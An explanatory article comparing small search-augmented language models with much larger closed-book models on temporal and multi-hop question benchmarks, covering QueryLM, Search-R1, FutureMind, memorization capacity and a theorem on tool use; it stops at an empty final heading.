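# Why small retrieval-augmented models can beat much larger language models on temporal and multi-hop questions

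## The claim and the terms it depends on

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. In the process it also learns facts, so it can often answer factual questions from its training alone. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds a few relevant passages, and software adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. A small model that can search sometimes gives more correct answers than a much larger one that cannot. Two natural places to look for this effect are temporal questions, whose correct answers depend on a date or the order of events, and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts.

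### What the claim is

On some question sets, a small model with retrieval scores higher than a much larger model answering closed-book, meaning without documents or search. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers in the network that training adjusts.

The word "some" is needed because small models with search don't always win on multi-hop questions. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) introduces QueryLM, a family of models that learn to search during their initial training. Across eight question sets, the 400-million-parameter version with web search scored slightly higher on average than two three-billion-parameter models without it, but it scored below both on each of the four multi-hop sets. "Larger" also needs care, because the result can depend on which model is used for comparison. *Where and Why Search-Augmented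 LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on fast-changing facts in which a 27-billion-parameter model with web search beat a 235-billion-parameter model without it, but lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, also without search.

The claim is also not about which model is better in general. With search switched off, the 400-million-parameter QueryLM did worse than open models of about its own size, and the comparison does not cover writing, programming or mathematics.

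Even the parameter count depends on what is included. The 400 million figure leaves out a table of extra vectors, one set per word-piece, that the network looks up as it runs. That table holds another 441 million numbers. Counting it makes the model about three and a half times smaller than a three-billion-parameter rival, rather than more than seven times smaller. The claim holds either way, but "far fewer" is less precise than it seems.

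### Answering from weights and answering from documents

A closed-book model answers without looking anything up, so its answers must come from parametric knowledge, the facts that training stored in its weights. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with non-parametric knowledge, meaning chunks of retrieved text.

A closed-book model may write out intermediate reasoning before its answer (chain of thought), or it may combine stored facts inside the network and write only the result (latent composition). *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (Prato, Sodhani et al., 2025) uses "latent" more broadly, for any closed-book multi-hop answer, and the models in its experiments first wrote out the articles they recalled. The narrower sense is more useful here because writing out the steps may be what lets a large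 model answer correctly.

A retrieval-augmented system has two main parts. The retriever picks passages for a query. The reader is the language model that answers from them. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MRAG*, describe two families of retriever. A sparse retriever, such as the long-standing BM25 formula, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. A dense retriever turns the query *q* and each passage *p* into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how similar the lists are:

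f(q, p) = sim(Enc_Q(q), Enc_P(p))

Here Enc_Q and Enc_P are the encoder networks, and sim is a similarity score such as the dot product. Many systems then run a slower model, a reranker, over the top results. Finally, the reader receives the question and the best passages.

The retrieved text can be very short. In the QueryLM tests, the model wrote its own search query, the system took the top three results, and software cut them down to at most eight sentences, roughly 1,200 characters. The model got one search for a single-fact question and up to two for a multi-hop question.

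A reader may not use the passages in its prompt. Grounding means basing an answer on the supplied text and not on memory. Ponkshe and colleagues test it by giving the model a passage altered to put Einstein's birth in 1889, ten years late, and measuring how far the model's preference moves toward the false date. A well-grounded reader's preference moves a long way, which is useful only when the passage is correct.

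### Hops, bridge entities and arity

A hop is one fact lookup in the chain that leads to an answer. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The first lookup finds Thom Yorke, and the second finds his date of birth. A bridge entity is the answer to one hop that the next hop needs as its starting point. Here it is Thom Yorke, whom the question never names.

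*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this by representing each question as a directed graph. Each node is a single-hop question, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second question depends on the answer to the first. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) instead counts hops as the separate contexts a question requires rather than the steps of inference, so two inferences from one paragraph would make one hop.

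If a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, and the hops are independent, it completes a chain of *k* hops with probability at most *p*^*k*. With *p* at 0.8, that is 0.64 for two hops and 0.41 for four. But some questions can be answered without completing the chain. Trivedi and colleagues found one in an existing dataset that was meant to require identifying Kurt Vonnegut as the author of one book before naming the satirical novel he was best known for. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs was known for a satirical novel, so a reader could answer without identifying the author. When the last hop can be answered on its own like this, the chance of success no longer falls as the chain grows, and a high score is weak evidence that a model can chain hops.

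Arity is the number of separate facts an answer must combine. For a plain chain it equals the number of hops, but the two differ when a question involves a comparison. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) includes the question "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" It needs four facts, two directors and two birth dates, so its arity is four, but its longest chain is two hops.

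Database designers use "arity" differently, to mean the number of slots in a relation, and their sense shows what a date adds. Mallen and colleagues define a fact as a triple of subject, relationship and object. In the triple "Benjamin Harrison, held office, US president", the relation has two slots, holder and office. A dated version needs four, for holder, office, start and end. A triple can have a date as its object, such as a date of birth, but it has no room for the period over which some other fact was true. That period is the fact's validity interval, and a term of office is the standard example.

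### Four kinds of temporal question

Zhang and colleagues split a temporal question into its main content and its temporal constraint. In "Who was the UK prime minister as of 6 May 2021?" the constraint is "as of 6 May 2021", and the answer, Boris Johnson, depends on a term that began on 24 July 2019. There are four kinds of constraint, which differ in how hard it is to find the relevant moment.

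Some questions give an explicit date, as in "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Others give the date implicitly by naming an event ("when X happened"), which adds a hop because the answerer must first find the event's date.

A current question ("who is now") refers to the time it is asked, so its answer can change while its wording stays the same. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, give the example "Who is the CEO of Twitter". A closed-book model has no information from after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, but it can still be right by luck. Vu and colleagues point out that *Succession* held the latest Emmy for best drama series when they wrote, and had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 might give the correct answer from outdated knowledge.

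Order questions ("who came after") depend on the sequence of events and may not need a calendar date. One example, from Trivedi and colleagues, is "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" It takes two hops, through Sam Nujoma to Hifikepunye Pohamba, so it is both a temporal and a multi-hop question. This overlap is common, and it is one reason people conflate arguments about the two types.

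### Who was president when the Eiffel Tower opened?

The question "Who was US president when the Eiffel Tower opened to the public?" takes two hops, and its date is implicit. The first hop finds the opening date, 15 May 1889. That date is the bridge to the second hop, which finds who was president then. Benjamin Harrison was president from 4 March 1889 to 4 March 1893, so the answer is Harrison.

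Now suppose the model has only the year. Grover Cleveland's first term ran from 4 March 1885 to 4 March 1889, so 1889 falls in both men's terms. In four-slot form the two facts are:

- (Cleveland, US president, 4 March 1885, 4 March 1889)
- (Harrison, US president, 4 March 1889, 4 March 1893)

The correct officeholder is the one whose term started on or before the date in question and ended after it. Only Harrison meets this test for 15 May 1889, but both Harrison and Cleveland meet it if the date is given only as "1889". A model that correctly recalls "the tower opened in 1889" and "Cleveland, 1885 to 1889" can therefore still name the wrong president. The undated triple "Cleveland was US president" doesn't help either, because it is true of two separate periods, the second starting in 1893.

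This is an easy example. Both facts appear in many documents, and a large model probably answers correctly from memory. Even a guess from the year alone would favor Harrison, who held office for about ten months of 1889. The example is useful because the question would have the same structure if the building were obscure and the office provincial.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from seven public sets of questions.

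- FreshQA, from Vu and colleagues, tests whether answers are up to date, with facts that never change, change slowly or change fast, plus questions that rest on a false premise.
- SimpleQA, from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tests recall of short facts that have a single, unchanging answer.
- PopQA, from Mallen and colleagues, tests recall of facts about famous and obscure subjects alike, including long-tail facts, the ones that few training documents mention.
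- HotpotQA, from Yang and colleagues, tests whether a system can combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA, from Ho and colleagues, tests explicit chains and comparisons built from Wikidata triples, some of them comparisons of dates.
- MuSiQue, from Trivedi and colleagues, tests chains of two to four hops, with filters that remove questions a model can answer by a shortcut.
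- Bamboogle, from Press and colleagues, tests difficult two-hop questions whose answers Wikipedia supports.

Some details of these datasets affect how to read their scores. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, but it has no questions about current facts because its rules exclude any whose answers change. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut it to 1,000 questions because the original had wrong labels, an uneven mix of topics and near-duplicates. The QueryLM tests used only MuSiQue's two-hop questions, so they don't measure performance on questions that need more steps. FreshQA mixes one-hop and multi-hop questions, so a single average can't separate trouble with dates from trouble with multi-hop questions.

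### The argument

The case for the small model rests on five empirical premises, any of which could fail for a particular pair of models. The third is not needed for a one-hop question about a dated fact. When a question requires a chain of facts, the third premise gives the small model an extra advantage over a rival that writes no steps, but the fourth and fifth must hold at every hop, so the small model has more chances to go wrong.

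1. A model's weights hold, and return when asked, only a limited share of the world's facts. Long-tail facts are the likeliest to be missing.
2. Remembered facts are weakly dated. The weights may return the holder of an office without the validity interval, or with an interval too coarse to settle the question, as with the year 1889.
3. Stored facts combine badly when the model writes no intermediate steps. Researchers measure this as the compositionality gap, which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the share of cases where a model gets both hops right separately and the combined question wrong.
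4. Retrieval supplies dated text one hop at a time, so the answer to one search can shape the next.
5. A small model can read that text and take the right answer from it.

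## Small models with search compared with larger models without it

Small models with search have a clear lead over larger closed-book models on questions about obscure single facts, and a smaller, less certain lead on questions about facts that change. Results are mixed on questions that require linking several facts.

In 2022 DeepMind published RETRO, a 7.5-billion-parameter model that looked up passages in a large text database as it wrote. It predicted unseen text about as well as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Meta's Atlas, from the same year, was tested directly on question answering. With 11 billion parameters and a search index, it answered just over 42% of Natural Questions (real queries typed into Google) after training on 64 examples. That was about three points more than Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and no search. Mallen and colleagues then narrowed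 down where the advantage lies. On the 4,000 PopQA questions about the least famous subjects, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a retriever beat a version of GPT-3 without one. Newer models have since replaced all the larger models in these comparisons, so the results are a poor guide to how a small model with search would do today.

### How QueryLM learns to search

The most detailed recent comparison comes from Ponkshe and colleagues, who built QueryLM in three main sizes of 400 million, 1.4 billion and 3.3 billion parameters. QueryLM is trained to search throughout training, whereas most models learn to use a search tool only after their main training is over.

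The training data is ordinary text with search results added. A large model, GLM-5.2, read 10,000 Wikipedia articles and marked places where a search would help predict an upcoming name, date or quantity, such as the gap between "Dante Alighieri was born in" and "May 1265". It then wrote a query for each place while seeing only the text before that place, which reduced the risk of the answer leaking into the query. A smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, learned from these examples and annotated the whole training corpus. For each query, software fetched ten passages from an index of 134 million web documents, kept the sentences that shared the most words with the query, and inserted them into the text. It discarded insertions that had too little in common with the text that followed on the original page.

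QueryLM then learned to predict the next word of these annotated pages, with one change to the usual objective:

L(θ) = − Σₜ 1[t ∉ R] · log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here x is the annotated page, R is the set of positions that hold retrieved text, and 1[t ∉ R] is 1 outside those positions and 0 inside them. Training rewards the model for writing the query and for predicting how the page continues, which is easier if it uses the search results, but not for reproducing the results themselves. The model therefore has less incentive to store facts in its weights that a search would supply. Scores without search fit this explanation. The 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM averaged 14.6% on eight question sets, against 16.7% for a conventional model of the same size and training compute. After both models were fine-tuned with many search examples, the gap grew to 5.0% against 15.4%.

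Training the 400-million-parameter model took about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly 6,700 times fewer than SmolLM3-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. That ratio excludes the compute used to annotate the corpus. Annotation probably took more compute than the training itself, since the annotating model is about ten times the size of the smallest QueryLM, but the total would still be thousands of times lower than SmolLM3's. SmolLM3 also learned to do much more than answer factual questions.

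### A narrow win that depends on obscure facts

The main comparison covers four sets of single-fact questions (Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions) and the four multi-hop sets described earlier. TriviaQA holds trivia questions, and WebQuestions comes from web search queries. None of the models had been fine-tuned for conversation, so each prompt included four worked examples. An answer counted as correct if the right string appeared in the first 24 tokens (word-pieces) of the output. QueryLM searched the open web through Tavily, a commercial search service. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

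| Question set | QueryLM 400M, no search | QueryLM 400M, with search | SmolLM3-3B, no search | Qwen2.5-3B, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12.2 | 59.2 | 56.5 | 44.3 |
| Natural Questions | 4.3 | 25.9 | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| PopQA | 8.2 | 37.3 | 20.3 | 17.0 |
| WebQuestions | 7.8 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 34.6 |
| HotpotQA | 9.2 | 19.9 | 20.6 | 21.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.2 | 20.3 | 25.3 | 25.9 |
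| MuSiQue (two-hop) | 0.6 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Bamboogle | 2.5 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| Average | 8.8 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 23.0 |

QueryLM, the small model, leads SmolLM3-3B by 1.2 points on average, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlap slightly. The lead comes entirely from PopQA. On the other seven sets, SmolLM3-3B averages 24.0% and QueryLM 23.0%. PopQA has the most long-tail facts of the eight sets, so a model that can store few facts in its weights should gain most from search there. QueryLM averaged 36.9% on the four single-fact sets, against 31.8% for SmolLM3-3B, but only 12.7% on the four multi-hop sets, against 15.4%.

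Some of the multi-hop losses mean little. HotpotQA is a tie within the margin of error, and Bamboogle has so few questions that its scores are uncertain by about five points either way. 2WikiMultiHopQA is a clear loss, but a strange one, because search lowered QueryLM's own score from 25.2% to 20.3%. Every closed-book model in the comparison, from 360 million to 3.3 billion parameters, scored between 20% and 26% on this set. Since size made so little difference, many of the correct answers were probably guesses. For example, a model guessing which of two named films had the older director would be right about half the time.

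Allowing QueryLM a second search on multi-hop questions added at most 1.7 points when Ponkshe and colleagues tested it with a fixed web index in place of Tavily. The fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model had that largest gain. The 400-million-parameter model gained 0.2 points before fine-tuning and 1.5 points after. The second search was optional, so these figures also reflect how often each model used it.

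The small model's advantage depended heavily on the search engine. A version of the 400-million-parameter model with about ten times the training compute averaged 26.7% with Tavily, a commercial search engine, and one search per question. It averaged 20.5% with a simple word-matching index of 134 million web documents, and 17.0% with the same kind of index over Wikipedia. SmolLM3-3B averaged 23.6%, so the small model beat it with Tavily but not with either word-matching index.

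A somewhat larger model, the 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM, does better on multi-hop questions. With web search, it averaged 30.3%. It scored higher than SmolLM3-3B on HotpotQA (24.1% against 20.6%) and MuSiQue (6.7% against 5.6%) and tied on Bamboogle, but still scored lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Because QueryLM has about half as many parameters as SmolLM3-3B, these results support a more modest version of the claim that small models with search can beat larger ones, but they support it better.

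### Facts that change

For temporal questions, Ponkshe and colleagues used the 500 test questions in FreshQA's April 2026 release. In this comparison, they used their own conventional 3.3-billion-parameter model as the closed-book baseline.

| Kind of question | QueryLM 400M, with search | Conventional 3.3B, no search |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that never change | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Facts that change slowly | 17.8 | 8.3 |
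| Facts that change fast | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Questions with a false premise | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| All questions | 21.8 | 13.2 |

The false-premise questions also count towards the three rows above them. The small model scores higher in every row, and its overall lead of 8.6 points is much larger than its lead on the eight general sets. Contrary to the argument about dates, the lead in points is widest on facts that never change and narrowest on facts that change fast. The lead is larger for changing facts only as a ratio, with the small model scoring roughly twice as high as its rival. That ratio is based on very few correct answers. On fast-changing facts, the percentages work out to about 12 correct against 6, and both models got more than nine in ten questions wrong.

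The larger model was also weak. It was trained with about 1/88 of the compute used for SmolLM3-3B, and its closed-book average on the eight general sets was 16.7%, compared with 23.6% for SmolLM3-3B. A better-trained model of the same size would probably have narrowed the gap on FreshQA too.

The stronger evidence on fast-changing facts is therefore the test by Hu, Singh and colleagues described earlier. The 27-billion-parameter model with search beat one closed-book model many times its size but lost to another, GPT-5.4. The loss is surprising because GPT-5.4 had no information about changes after its knowledge cutoff. The most likely explanation is that many "fast-changing" answers had not changed since GPT-5.4 was trained, and that the small model sometimes failed to find or use the newer answers.

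An older result from *Towards Robust Temporal Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023) does not support the claim, although it appears to. The paper introduces questions that combine several dates or periods. One asks who owned Chelsea F.C. while Thomas Tuchel was head coach, and the full answer is Roman Abramovich and Todd Boehly. The paper calls these questions multi-hop, but it uses "hop" to mean a time expression, not a fact lookup. It compares GPT-4 with fine-tuned versions of T5, a family of much smaller models that Google released in 2019. The most successful version, T5-large, has about 770 million parameters.

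In one setting, the software gave each model a list of relevant facts with start and end dates. In the other, the models worked from web articles, including a Wikipedia page and Google results. The score is the share of multi-hop questions for which a model gave every correct answer and no wrong ones.

| What the models received | Best T5-large | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dated facts | 85.0 | 51.6 |
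| Web articles | 31.2 | 14.0 |

Both models had documents in both settings, so the comparison doesn't test search against memory. It isn't quite a fair test of reading either, because the T5 models trained on about 6,500 questions built from the same templates as the test, while GPT-4 got a single example. The best T5 models also trained on about 51,000 more questions about invented people and companies. On a measure that gives partial credit, the two scored almost the same when given web articles, at 39.1 and 37.2.

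The study does show that a small model can learn to handle validity intervals, and that a large one can make mistakes even when given the dates. One question asked where the physicist Hans Kramers worked in September 1931. According to the supplied facts, he was at Utrecht from 1926 to 1934, at Delft from 1931, and at Leiden only from 1934. GPT-4 answered Delft and Leiden. This bears on the fifth premise, that a small model can read dated text and take the right answer from it.

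### Small search agents on single facts

QueryLM is a research model that uses few resources per question. The small search agents of 2025 are closer to practical use. They can search many times, open web pages and reason between steps. Their developers usually report results on SimpleQA, where the agents score very high.

*Jan-nano Technical Report* (Dao and Vu, 2025) reports that Jan-nano scored 83.2% on SimpleQA. Jan-nano is a four-billion-parameter model that reaches its search tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. Its successor, Jan-v1, has the same number of parameters and scored 91.1%, according to its maker, Jan (2025). Jan attributes this score to scaling and fine-tuning and compares the model with a 70-billion-parameter one from Perplexity, a company that sells AI search. The score almost certainly depends on search as well,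 because a model of this size stores very few of the facts that SimpleQA tests. Qwen3-4B, from the family on which Jan built both models, scores 3.8% without search.

That last figure comes from *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025), a paper from Fractal AI Research. *Fathom-DeepResearch* also reports closed-book scores for much stronger models on the same questions, which the Jan figures lack. Fractal's agent, Fathom-Search-4B, is Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and searches that find new information. All the scores in the next table are from Fractal, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4o or o3, but they are presumably far larger than four billion parameters.

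| Question set | Jan-nano 4B, with search | Fathom-Search-4B, with search | GPT-4o, no search | o3, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 83.2 | 90.0 | 34.7 | 49.4 |
| WebWalkerQA | 33.7 | 50.0 | 3.2 | 14.0 |
| FRAMES | 43.4 | 64.8 | 52.4 | 43.2 |
| Seal0 | 6.2 | 22.5 | 7.2 | 14.0 |
| MuSiQue | 23.9 | 33.2 | 34.0 | 48.9 |

WebWalkerQA contains questions whose answers are several clicks deep in a website. FRAMES mixes simple questions with ones that need several Wikipedia articles. Seal0 contains questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results.

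On SimpleQA, the small models win by more than 30 points, mostly because they have search. When Fractal gave Qwen3-4B a search tool without the special training, its score rose from 3.8% to 67.7%, already well ahead of o3. This is the strongest evidence for the claim, but it is limited to single facts. With the web available, a recall test such as SimpleQA only checks whether a model can look something up, which a small model can usually do.

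On benchmarks other than SimpleQA, the small models' lead depends on the agent. Jan-nano beats both o3 and GPT-4o on WebWalkerQA, but on FRAMES it does no better than o3 and worse than GPT-4o, and it loses to both on Seal0 and MuSiQue. Fathom-Search-4B beats both on every benchmark except MuSiQue. However, GPT-4.1-mini, which is probably a larger model, did much of the reading for it. When Fathom-Search-4B opened a web page, GPT-4.1-mini read the page and returned the relevant evidence.

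Closed-book scores on FRAMES are high for questions that seem to need several documents. *Open Deep Search* (2025), which presents an open-source search system, reports tests of GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1 without internet access and describes the reasoning models as "surprisingly good" on both FRAMES and SimpleQA.

### Chains of facts

A fairer test of the multi-hop claim would use related models, so that size and search are the main differences. Two studies come close.

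Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models to search. The model reasons in writing and issues a query, the system inserts three Wikipedia passages, and this repeats until the model answers. The model is rewarded only when its final answer exactly matches the reference. As a control, they trained the same models without search, using the same kind of reward, to reason in writing from memory.

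The useful comparison is between the three-billion-parameter model with search and the seven-billion-parameter model without it. On average the smaller one won, 32.5% to 27.6%. Its biggest lead was again on PopQA, 37.8% to 20.2%, almost the same scores as QueryLM and SmolLM3-3B got there. On the multi-hop sets the leads were smaller:

- HotpotQA: 32.4% against 24.2%
- 2WikiMultiHopQA: 31.9% against 27.3%
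- MuSiQue: 10.3% against 8.3%
- Bamboogle: 26.4% against 29.6%, a loss for the smaller model

The larger closed-book model in these results had also learned to write out its reasoning, so the small model's advantage doesn't come from the larger one lacking a chain of thought. But the larger model is only about twice the size. The result also depends on the small model's starting point. When Jin and colleagues started from the base version of the three-billion-parameter model, without instruction tuning, it still beat the same larger model on HotpotQA, but it tied on 2WikiMultiHopQA and lost on MuSiQue and, by a wide margin, on Bamboogle.

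*FutureMind* (Yang, Li and colleagues at Xiaomi, 2026) covers a wider gap in size. It tests Qwen2.5 models from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters on four multi-hop question sets, with Google as the search engine and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the paper's proposed method, a teacher model plans the search for a smaller one, so those scores would blur the comparison. The paper also tests a simpler baseline, Search-o1, in which the model decides when to search.

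| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B, searching as it reasons | Qwen2.5-72B, no search |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.8 | 38.6 |
| FRAMES | 38.3 | 32.2 |
| MuSiQue | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Bamboogle | 51.2 | 67.2 |
| Average | 43.3 | 39.1 |

This is the best evidence that a small model can beat a much larger closed-book one on questions that require chaining facts, but the result varies by question set. The 7-billion-parameter model with search scores higher on three of the four sets, but its lead on average depends on 2WikiMultiHopQA, just as QueryLM's depended on PopQA. Without 2WikiMultiHopQA, the larger model leads by about a point and a half. The 3-billion-parameter model, searching in the same way, averaged 28.1%, which beat the 7-billion-parameter model without search but not the 14-billion-parameter one.

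Whether the small model beat the larger one depended on how it searched. With a single search that used the question itself as the query, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.0%, well below the larger closed-book model's 39.1%. One search can find the bridge entity, but the model can't use it to look up the answer without searching again. QueryLM's results seem to conflict with this, since it gained almost nothing from a second search. But QueryLM is far smaller and answers in a few words without reasoning between searches, so it may not have been able to turn the first result into a good second query.

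The larger closed-book model scored higher on Bamboogle in all three of these tests. Press and colleagues chose Bamboogle's questions because Google answered them incorrectly, so they are hard for a small model that relies on a search engine. The two facts behind each question come from Wikipedia, so a large model may well have learned both.

MuSiQue is the only multi-hop dataset used in all four studies. The scoring and the questions differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

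| Study | Small model with search | Larger model without search |
|---|---|---|
| Ponkshe and colleagues | QueryLM 400M: 3.8 | SmolLM3-3B: 5.6 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B: 10.3 | Qwen2.5-7B: 8.3 |
| Yang, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B: 23.8 | Qwen2.5-72B: 18.4 |
| Singh and colleagues | Fathom-Search-4B: 33.2 | GPT-4o: 34.0; o3: 48.9 |

The last row fits the claim least well. Fathom-Search-4B was trained on MuSiQue questions with three or more hops and could make more than 20 tool calls per question, yet it only matched GPT-4o and scored almost 16 points below o3. o3 reasons at length before answering, and it may have learned most of the facts in training, since MuSiQue dates from 2021 and draws on Wikipedia, which is in every large model's training data. Even with search available, o3 answered some MuSiQue and FRAMES questions correctly without using it.

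Singh and colleagues were concerned that a model gains little from learning to search if it can answer its training questions from memory. They created about 5,000 new multi-hop questions, each with at least one hop that depends on information from 2024 or later, and kept only those that GPT-4o got wrong without search. Because these questions are both multi-hop and temporal, they are the kind that should most favor a small model with search. But they can't be used to measure the size of its advantage, because the filter removed every question that GPT-4o could answer without search.

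## How many facts a model's weights can hold and return

A closed-book model can miss a fact because training never stored it in the weights, or because the model fails to recall a fact that is stored. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the cause affects the comparison with a small model that can search. Only a bigger network or more training will supply a missing fact, whereas a longer chain of thought may bring out a stored one, in which case the larger model loses less by having no documents.

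### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage with invented people. They generated up to 10 million biographies, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city, and trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them from scratch. Software picked the details at random, so they knew exactly how much information each biography held. There are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of details, which comes to 47.6 bits per person, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. They then scored each model by the bits it had learned per parameter:

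R = [N · log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N · log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the 160 million possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of details, and P the number of parameters. p₁ and p₂ are the model's average prediction errors on names and on details. A model that predicts every detail perfectly has p₂ = 0 and is credited with the full 47.6 bits per person, while one that predicts details at random gets no credit for them.

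Across depths and widths, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models learned almost all the facts when these amounted to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. By that rule, a model of about 290 million parameters could learn all 10 million biographies. These conditions were close to ideal, because the models saw each fact 1,000 times in varied wording and saw no other text. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000.

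Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure from a simpler task. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. Each token was drawn with equal probability from 2,048 options and so carries 11 bits, which makes 704 bits per string. They measured memory as the number of bits saved by using the trained model to encode the strings. As they added strings, this total rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added very little.

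The two estimates count different things. Repeating a memorized string is easier than answering a question about a person, and only Allen-Zhu and Li checked that fine-tuned models could answer questions from what they had stored, so their figure of 2 bits per parameter is the better guide here. Neither figure necessarily applies to other networks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the Morris method to random labels in a family of tiny transformers, the smallest of which stored only about 5,000 bits, and gets 0.78 bits per parameter. All three measurements used models with at most half a billion parameters.

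Allen-Zhu and Li also conclude that a well-trained 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. The 14 billion follows from their measurements, but the comparison also assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, since they put the two sources at 20.5 billion words. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites a much less hopeful 2024 calculation that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters. Real training is also far from ideal. Morris and colleagues note that one 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 the size of that text.

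### What a date costs

An idealised example shows how much storage dates add. Suppose a fact names the holder of an office, who could be any of a million people. Identifying the holder takes log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits. Now add the start and end dates of the term, each a day in the same century. A century has 36,525 days, so each date takes about 15 bits and the pair about 30. The end cannot come before the start, which saves one bit. The dated fact therefore takes about 50 bits, two and a half times as much as the undated one. At 2 bits per parameter, a three-billion-parameter model that stored nothing else would have room for about 300 million undated facts or 120 million dated ones.

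Real dates take fewer bits than this because they follow patterns. If each holder takes over on the day the last one leaves, one date per holder is enough, and the total falls to about 35 bits. A model could also save space by storing only years, at under 7 bits each. That brings the dated fact down to about 33 bits, but it loses the precision needed to separate the two presidents who held office in 1889. The example also leaves out the bits needed to store which offices exist, which would narrow the ratio. Still, dropping the day and month first makes sense when a model is short of space.

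### Why a tool escapes the limit

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, turned the contrast between weights and search into a theorem. Odonnat (2026) set out its terms in a talk of the same title. Each fact is an undated triple of name, attribute and value, such as (Kim Perial, birthplace, United Kingdom). A class of models "can solve" recall if, for every possible set of facts, some setting of the weights answers every question correctly. The theorem has two parts:

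- If the models must answer from their weights, the number of parameters has to grow at least in proportion to the number of facts.
- If the models can query a suitable tool, there is a transformer of fixed size that answers every question, however many people the facts cover.

A counting argument, which Allen-Zhu and Li give in its simplest form, explains the limit on weights. Take F facts, each with V equally possible values. There are V^F possible sets of facts. One setting of the weights gives one answer to each question, so it can be right about only one of those sets. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) settings. It follows that

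P ≥ F · log₂(V) / b

With a million possible values and 16-bit weights, each fact needs at least 1.25 parameters. At the measured 2 bits, it needs 10.

The proof for the tool is by construction. When a user asks where Kim Perial was born, the model writes a request to a database for the birthplace of Kim Perial, the database returns "United Kingdom", and the model puts that into a sentence. The network has to recognise which attribute the question is about, copy the name into the request and copy the value into the answer. Adding more people to the database makes none of these steps harder. The network may well have to grow if the database gains more kinds of attribute, a case the theorem does not cover.

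The team trained small models on sets of up to about 100,000 facts and looked for the smallest one that recalled at least 95% of them. For models answering from their weights, the required model size grew linearly with the number of facts. For models that used a database as a tool, it stopped growing beyond a certain number of facts. Below that number, the tool-using models had memorized the answers, and above it they could also query databases they had never seen. The team also fine-tuned existing models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 new facts. Memorizing the facts took many more training steps than learning to use the tool, and it lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

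The theorem's result depends heavily on its assumptions. The counting argument treats the facts as independent, but the team's experiments show that a smaller model is enough when facts are correlated. The questions follow fixed templates, and each needs a single lookup. The most important assumption is that the tool always returns the right value for the right name. A web search engine can return passages that are irrelevant, out of date or about someone else with the same name. QueryLM's scores fell by almost ten points when a Wikipedia index replaced a commercial search engine, which shows how much the retrieval tool can affect results. The theorem establishes that a small model need not be limited by its memory, but not that it will find or correctly read the right passage.

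### Why rare facts suffer most

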